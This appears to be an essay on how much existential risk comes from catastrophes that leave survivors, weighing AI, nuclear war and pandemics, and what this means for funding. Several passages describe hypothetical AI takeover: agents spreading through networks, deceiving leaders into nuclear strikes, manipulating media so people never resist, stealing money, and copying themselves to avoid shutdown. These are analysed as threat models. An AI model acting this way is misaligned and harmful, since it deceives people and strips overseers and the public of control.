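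People might not recover from misuse of AI by those who want to rule, because a dictatorship that relied on AI might be as hard to remove from power as an AI system. Beckstead thought misuse was arguably more likely than extinction by a misaligned agent. In the GiveWell post, he classed it as a level 1 event "or perhaps a negative trajectory change", so he did not assume that people would recover from every case of misuse.

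AI could also start a war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways this might happen that Vermeer's team at RAND considered. A government might deliberately give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. AI might deceive leaders into launching a strike, using false technical data or propaganda about an enemy. Or an AI system might break into the computers that control the weapons. In the first two cases, governments would still run whatever survived the war. The third is more worrying, since a system that could seize nuclear weapons might be able to seize other things too.

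Infrastructure might fail without anyone attacking it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that if essential institutions depend on the same AI models, their failures may no longer be isolated. A single fault could then stop payments, power and food deliveries in many countries at once. People would keep control, but recovery could be harder than after a similar failure today. If AI had done most skilled work for a generation, few survivors would know how to run a power station or chemical plant without it.

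In a failed takeover, AI systems try to seize control and people stop them, perhaps after enormous losses. It may not be obvious at the time whether the attempt has failed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about such a crisis, which RAND ran four times. The players acted as senior American security officials advising the president after a cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attack was the work of uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computer networks and damaging economies and militaries. RAND gave the players no motive for the agents.

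People facing such agents might have to shut down networks they need for food and power, and a few surviving copies could restart the crisis. Governments are also poorly prepared to judge when the danger has passed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus even on the best warning signs. Still, only a successful takeover would leave people without control. If they removed the agents, they would face an ordinary recovery, with no opponent working against them.

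### How much depends on the share of takeovers

Suppose that a share *s* of the AI catastrophes with survivors are successful takeovers, counting dictatorships that AI keeps in power, and that these have a conditional existential risk of *a*. If *r* is the conditional existential risk for all the other AI catastrophes with survivors, the overall rate for AI is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*r*

The table uses invented values of 80 percent for *a* and 5 percent for *r*. The shares in the first column are invented too.

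| Share that are takeovers | Overall conditional existential risk | Share of permanent losses due to takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 9% | 46% |
| 15% | 16% | 74% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 87% |

If takeovers make up 30 percent of AI catastrophes with survivors, the overall rate of permanent loss is above the superforecasters' break-even rate of 22 percent but below the AI experts' 33 percent. If they make up 5 percent, the rate is far below both, and direct extinction would be the larger part of AI's risk. Even then, takeovers would cause nearly half of the permanent losses from catastrophes with survivors.

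The prospects of ordinary recovery affect the overall rate most when takeovers are rare. Doubling *r* from 5 to 10 percent would raise that rate by about half if takeovers made up 5 percent of these catastrophes, but by about an eighth if they made up 30 percent.

Nobody has a good estimate of *s*, and it probably changes over time. An AI system that can help a terrorist design a pathogen may be far from able to run a country, so the earliest AI catastrophes would mostly be misuse, accidents or failed takeovers. The share of successful takeovers would rise as systems became more capable. This may help explain why the superforecasters' break-even rate for AI was only about 1 percent for the period to 2030.

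### Why forecasters doubted that AI would kill everyone

Many participants in the 2022 tournament thought killing nearly everyone would be too difficult even for a very capable AI system. One team called this perhaps the most common argument against extinction. Another noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to isolated tribes that don't depend on the outside world. To leave fewer than 5,000 people, the tournament's threshold for extinction, an AI system would have to reach even groups like these.

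An AI system might have little reason to spend resources searching every small island for survivors. One team compared remote villagers to raccoons, since an AI system would have no need to exterminate either. Others thought that people might be useful to AI, or that it might look for resources in space rather than on Earth. Some expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to fight back while the system was still trying to gain control of mines, robots and chip factories.

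Participants on the other side replied that AI could kill people without looking for them. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet so that computers run better. Several AI systems might also fight each other and kill humanity as a side effect. These examples are speculative, but they do answer the point about remote populations, because people in the Sahara would also die without oxygen.

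The skeptical arguments also have different implications for the long run. If armies could stop an AI system before it gained control, AI would be less dangerous in every respect. In the comparison with raccoons, however, the system has already taken control, and people would survive in large numbers, as raccoons do, but have no say in what happens to the world.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a permanent AI takeover this century. If every such takeover killed everyone, the whole 2 percent would be direct risk. If half of them left a few million people alive in remote places, 1 percent would be direct risk and 1 percent indirect, but the total would still be 2 percent. So arguments that people would survive in remote places can make AI look more like other hazards, but they don't lower the total risk.

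### What RAND's study established

Vermeer's team made the most careful case against AI causing human extinction. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that even if an AI system aimed nuclear weapons at the places with the most to burn, it could not produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team also thinks that a few thousand survivors of a pandemic could eventually rebuild the human population.

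However, the team considered heating the planet with industrial gases a true extinction threat. This could refute its hypothesis that no scenario was conclusive, although it was unclear how AI would help cause the heating. The gas required would weigh less than the plastic people produce each year. But somebody would have to make it on purpose and hide the effort, and the team concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

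Combining methods would make extinction easier to cause. A pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the towns where survivors had gathered. The team also warned that a viable population could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This is one of the indirect routes Beckstead had in mind, and it could follow an AI attack as easily as it could follow a war.

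The team also expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (study quoted in The Sociable). Survivors of an attack made while AI still depended on that infrastructure would therefore not have to defeat the AI before rebuilding.

*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the team's main conclusion vastly overconfident. It argues that AI might take over news and social media and change what people believe so that they never resist. AI might also steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it could not do itself. The reply acknowledges that this is speculation and that calculation cannot settle the question.

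This criticism is only partly fair, because Vermeer's team did list the ability to persuade people among the things an AI system would need. But the three scenarios are easier to resist if people are still free to organize. A system that had already gained control could take decades to wipe people out, and nobody could inspect its factories, so a slow method such as producing gases would be much more practical. Control would help less with nuclear weapons, unless the system also built many more of them.

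MIRI goes much further than this reply and regards human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt the development of such systems. The RAND study does not directly test that claim, because Vermeer's team asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried and did not study permanent loss of control. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". The study is therefore a reason to lower the estimated probability that AI directly causes extinction, but it provides little evidence about how often AI would take over or whether people could ever regain control.

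Whether a takeover kills everyone matters enormously to the people alive at the time. How much it matters for the long run depends on *a*, and the more permanent the takeover is, the less it matters. If survivors have a 20 percent chance of eventually regaining control and a good future, killing them destroys that chance, which is a fifth of the future's expected value. If they have no chance, humanity has already lost nearly everything through the takeover.

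### What the concerned and the skeptical agreed on

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which ran in April and May 2023, shows how much the disagreement depends on which outcomes people count. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

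For eight weeks the skeptics and the concerned participants read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said one reason was the public and political attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

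Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both groups also gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, so doubt about progress in AI doesn't seem to explain it either. They disagreed about what would happen next. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

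The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. The skeptics were also less willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned. One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would report by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

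The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, a misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median estimate for the chance of at least one of these outcomes was 40 percent, and the skeptics' was 30 percent. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate had been about 170 times the skeptics'.

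The institute changed both the list of outcomes and the period, so these figures can't show exactly how much each contributed to the change. If the skeptics had spread their 30 percent evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percent would fall before 2100, nearly 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. The wider list would then explain a lot of the change. But if they expected most of the danger after AI became dominant, around 2450, the longer period would matter more.

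Some of the added outcomes would not be permanent. People could recover from a halving of the population, and their well-being might improve after a few decades. So the skeptics' 30 percent is compatible with thinking that AI is much like other hazards, in that few of the many disasters it could cause would be permanent.

The narrower definition has the opposite problem of leaving out some permanent losses. It covers extinction and any collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left ten million people alive beside a huge machine-run economy would not count, even if those people never made another important decision. One commenter, who otherwise gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. For someone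 with that view, a definition that counts extinction but not loss of control leaves out most of the danger.

### Many small harms and one shock

AI might also contribute to an existential catastrophe without a takeover or a single enormous disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it never recovers. The paper contrasts this with a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

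Kasirzadeh explains the process in four steps. First, something small goes wrong, such as an error in one AI model. The effects then spread to other systems that depend on it. They grow as each failure overloads something else or feeds back to where the trouble started. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. Because economies, governments and armed forces are closely connected, trouble in one can weaken the others.

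Her main example is an imagined 2040 in which convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread in democracies as well as dictatorships, and nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. None of these problems would end civilization by itself, but an outbreak would be much harder to contain among people who no longer believed official warnings or trusted their government.

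In Kasirzadeh's account, the economy and the state break down, whereas in gradual disempowerment the economy goes on working without people. AI systems would presumably lose their electricity too. The survivors would need food, fuel and working institutions, as they would after a nuclear war. AI would then be a risk factor, and the catastrophe would be an ordinary case of Beckstead's indirect route.

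Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 20 percent chance of a severe worldwide shock this century. Suppose also that such a shock would cause civilizational collapse 5 percent of the time in a healthy society, but 25 percent of the time in one that AI had weakened. The weakening would then raise the chance of collapse from 1 to 5 percent. If 5 to 10 percent of collapses are permanent, as MacAskill estimated, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of existential risk. For comparison, the superforecasters estimated a 0.38 percent chance that AI would directly cause extinction.

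Bales (2025) explores a related threat with different evidence and regards the two accounts as complementary. The last step of the accumulative hypothesis needs more support, because weakened institutions can explain why a modest shock might bring down civilization but not why people could never rebuild it. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Societies repair some of the damage as it accumulates, and AI could help, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do.

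Forecasts of AI risk may miss this route altogether. If the final shock were a natural pandemic, a forecaster could reasonably count all the deaths as pandemic deaths, even if a society that AI had not already weakened would have contained the outbreak.

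## What the argument implies for prevention and preparedness

Beckstead's argument is about how much of the danger to the long-term future comes from catastrophes that leave survivors. A funder also needs to know how much of that danger an extra dollar would remove, so two equally large risks can deserve very different amounts of money.

Suppose that war and pandemics each carry a 0.2 percent existential risk this century. The first $100 million spent on pandemics lowers that risk by 0.02 percentage points, the second by 0.01, and the third by 0.003. War is harder to prevent, so the first $100 million spent on it lowers the risk by only 0.005 points. On these invented figures, a funder with $300 million should spend $200 million on pandemics and $100 million on war.

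### Shulman's objection and Beckstead's answer

In comments on GiveWell's blog, Carl Shulman agreed that the total expected harm from catastrophes with survivors is often roughly as large as the harm from extinction events. But he suspected that the institutions responsible for each hazard mostly give no extra priority to its worst forms. Nuclear winter and the most extreme climate scenarios, for example, had almost no scientific literature. If people neglect extinction more than lesser catastrophes, an extra dollar might achieve more when spent on preventing extinction, even if the total expected harms are equal.

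Beckstead replied that supporters of the extinction focus had mostly argued from importance rather than neglect. He then went through the hazards and concluded that the two levels were about equally neglected.

| Hazard | Beckstead's view of the attention it received in 2015 |
|---|---|
| AI | Very little, whether for loss of control or for governments using AI as a weapon or a tool of oppression |
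| Natural pandemics | Almost no discussion of extinction, but reasonably so, because it is so unlikely |
| Engineered pandemics | Very little at either level, and much less than natural pandemics |
| Atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) | Extremely little at either level |
| Geoengineering | Very little at either level, and none that he knew of for extinction |
| Geomagnetic storms | None for extinction, but there is essentially no such risk |
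| Nuclear war | Less for nuclear winter than for other nuclear issues, though war between the United States and Russia still received substantial attention |

He thought Shulman's point was strongest for disaster shelters, which might let humanity recover from what would otherwise be extinction, but his own earlier research had found limited room for improvement there. Shulman accepted these points and added that neglect is only one of several factors that multiply together. For instance, shelters might look neglected as protection against extinction but already have plenty of funding for other reasons.

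Beckstead's answer is a persuasive reply to a general rule, but his list rests partly on what he called a "casual impression" and describes the world in 2015. Attention to AI has grown a lot since then, so a funder would have to check each hazard again.

Often one measure reduces the risk of both global and existential catastrophe, which makes the choice between them matter less. Preventing a nuclear war, for example, prevents it whether it would have left survivors or killed everyone. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* makes a similar point about health spending. It estimates that reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons would cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved, if future lives count. But it doesn't conclude that all health spending should go to this, because ordinary health programs probably reduce existential risk too, and some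 are very cost-effective. Eradicating smallpox cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of lives.

### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, either at once or after a failed recovery. To cause extinction, a hazard has to get through all three, so its probability is

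*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. (These letters have other meanings elsewhere.)

If *c* is 10 percent, *g* is 20 percent and *e* is 1 percent, then *p* is 0.02 percent. Halving any of the three numbers halves *p*, even though halving *c* removes five percentage points and halving *e* removes only half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to look for the number they can halve the most times with a given budget. A number close to 100 percent is usually harder to halve. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth does global damage immediately, so *g* is almost 100 percent and little can be done to lower it. Money for reducing asteroid risk should go to deflecting asteroids or securing food for after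 an impact.

The cheapest improvements to any layer eventually run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three, though a small one may do the most good in a single layer. The layers can also interfere with each other. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

The formula covers only extinction. To include Beckstead's other routes, *e* would have to be the chance that a global catastrophe ends in any permanent loss, such as a lasting tyranny. In the example, global catastrophes have a 2 percent chance of happening. Halving either *c* through prevention or *g* through response lowers that chance to 1 percent and halves the expected deaths. Halving *e* helps the long run as much but saves few of the people whom the first disaster would kill. Anyone unsure how much weight to give the distant future therefore has a reason to favor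 prevention and response when the long-run benefits are similar.

### What reserves and refuges can protect against

Prevention usually has to target a specific hazard. A treaty on nuclear missiles won't stop a pandemic. Resilience applies more widely, because survivors of very different disasters have many of the same needs. Food reserves could help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and refuges could protect people from both infection and famine. Stored technical knowledge would help anyone trying to rebuild.

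*No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places could withstand seven hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. The most common sources of resilience are geographic isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government, and decentralized systems without a single point of failure. Australia is resilient to the widest range of hazards, but no place is resilient to all seven, and even Australia would need continued trade. These advantages can conflict; for example, an isolated country may escape an epidemic but find it harder to import what it needs afterwards.

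A rough calculation shows how valuable general preparation could be. The superforecasters' median estimates for a global catastrophe with survivors by 2100 from nuclear weapons, natural and engineered pathogens, and non-anthropogenic events add up to about 5.8 percent. If 5 percent of these catastrophes would end in permanent loss, and better preparation could halve that share, it would remove about 0.14 percentage points of existential risk. Cutting the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by nearly two-fifths would have the same effect. But halving the share might be very difficult, since grain stores, for example, would not prevent a second war and a dictator could seize them.

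Reserves would also help after an AI-designed pandemic or an AI-assisted attack on power grids, since people would still be in control. Reserves would do little against a successful AI takeover, which survivors would have to reverse before they could rebuild freely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a hostile AI agent as an "agency risk", in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an agent could anticipate and counter survival plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still think that isolated, self-sufficient and permanently staffed underground refuges might help against agency risks. But a refuge that kept a few people alive under a permanent takeover would save little of humanity's potential.

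For an AI takeover, *e* is probably close to 1 and hard to reduce, much like *g* for an asteroid, so money is better spent on keeping dangerous systems from being built or released and, if that fails, on stopping them early. Response may be difficult too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect the damage from a hostile AI to grow in one or two large steps, or else very fast, and either would leave few chances to intervene. They also warn that a disaster can disable the plans for dealing with it, as when instructions for a power cut are stored on a computer. An emergency plan for uncontrolled AI should therefore not depend on networks the AI might have taken over.

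### A case based on people alive today

Many people don't accept Beckstead's starting assumption that the distant future matters more than everything else. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that, even without this assumption, governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) lists their work among recent studies.

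Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than Beckstead's. They use Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying if one occurred. The average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is therefore about 1 percent per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

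They propose a package including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If the average person would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and its main estimate for 2021 is $11.8 million. The calculation then has four steps:

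1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million each, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 79 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth about $510 billion. The calculation leaves out everyone in other countries.

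The weakest number in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They support it mainly by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. At their most cautious prices, the package would have to reduce the risk by about 0.06 points to break even. Another weakness is that Ord's AI figure is for existential catastrophe, which need not involve 5 billion deaths. If the true risk per decade were a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to eliminate a third of it to break even. Expecting that seems optimistic, though the cheapest measures in the package might still be worthwhile.

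Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the distant future, because the best measures would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further measures would reduce the risk by less. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting over a thousand people, and that such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the existential risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of an outbreak would reduce that risk by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 points if better monitoring had already halved the chance of an outbreak becoming existential.

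The two policies would still differ on refuges, which would save few people now alive but could matter enormously later. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would raise about $1.65 billion a year. The policies would also differ on nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent but the existential risk from it at 0.1 percent, so preventing one looks more valuable when the aim is to save lives now than when it is to reduce existential risk.

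*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* also finds large benefits from halving all non-natural catastrophic risks for a century. But its main model doesn't discount the future and counts lives over a million-year scale, so this finding won't persuade someone who rejects Beckstead's assumption.

### Whether high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of that assumption for the sake of argument. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it now is much less valuable than people think.

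In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value *v*, and humanity has the same chance *h* of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *h*) / *h*

If *h* is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If *h* is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999. Lowering the risk by a fraction *f* for this century alone has a benefit of *fv*, whatever the value of *h*, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. When *h* is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk, but humanity will probably die out sooner even if it survives this century, and the two effects cancel out.

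The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called this period a "time of perils", in which people have gained dangerous technology faster than the wisdom to handle it. If the danger ends, surviving this century could lead to a very long future. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period.

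| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The benefit is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the main reasons to expect this. He sees no sign that humanity will become wiser fast enough. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but safety technology can be dangerous. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but for many centuries it probably would not protect them from engineered pathogens or hostile AI.

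He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to him that superintelligence is not a risk people run again every century. If it is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, that danger is over. A benign superintelligence might then neutralize the other risks. This is a reasonable objection to a model with constant risk, but it doesn't show that the risk would fall to one in ten thousand per century and stay there.

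Certainty isn't necessary, though. Suppose someone gives only a 1 percent chance to the best case in the table and otherwise expects a constant 20 percent risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7*v*. That is 17 times its value if the risk is certain to stay at 20 percent, but about a hundredth of its value in the best case. A more precise estimate depends on how risk changes over time and how long the effects of an intervention last. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to include both.

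Thorstad's objection weakens the case for a dual focus less than the case for an extinction focus. Suppose the future is worth only four centuries and value depends on the number of people. A catastrophe that lowered the population by a fifth for a century would then lose about a twentieth as much value as extinction. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe with survivors was about 53 times as likely as nuclear extinction, so catastrophes with survivors would account for most of the expected loss from nuclear war, even if recovery were certain.

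If the danger is temporary, lesser catastrophes also matter because they could prolong it, as in Beckstead's risky stall. If the risk is 20 percent per century, a delay that extended the danger from two centuries to ten would lower humanity's chance of surviving it from 64 to 11 percent. *Extinction of the human species* argues, more hopefully, that a civilization that avoids lesser catastrophes will have more resources and better institutions for dealing with a threat of extinction.

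Thorstad also accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today, whatever happens later, so his objection does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's case.

### How Open Philanthropy approached the choice

In 2015, Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks covered pandemics, advanced AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Geomagnetic storms carry almost no direct risk of extinction, so a funder focused strictly on extinction would have had little reason to include them.

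Beckstead wrote that he and his colleagues might substantially change their approach if they came to think that catastrophes with survivors mattered much less for the long run. But he also mentioned reasons for a dual focus that would hold either way. More people would support work on disasters that seem likely, and such disasters may be easier to plan for. A dual focus also makes sense for someone who isn't sure that the long-term future should take priority over everything else.

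None of these reasons determines how much money should go to reducing AI risk. Spending levels around 2020 suggest that an extra dollar might have achieved more for AI safety than for biosecurity even if the two risks had been equal, unless AI safety was much harder to improve. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies and others spent billions on making AI more capable. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity in 2019 at about $3 billion, 60 times the estimate for AI safety, though they say that much of it was poorly suited to the worst biological threats. These figures are several years old, and the advantage of funding AI safety shrinks as more money goes into it.
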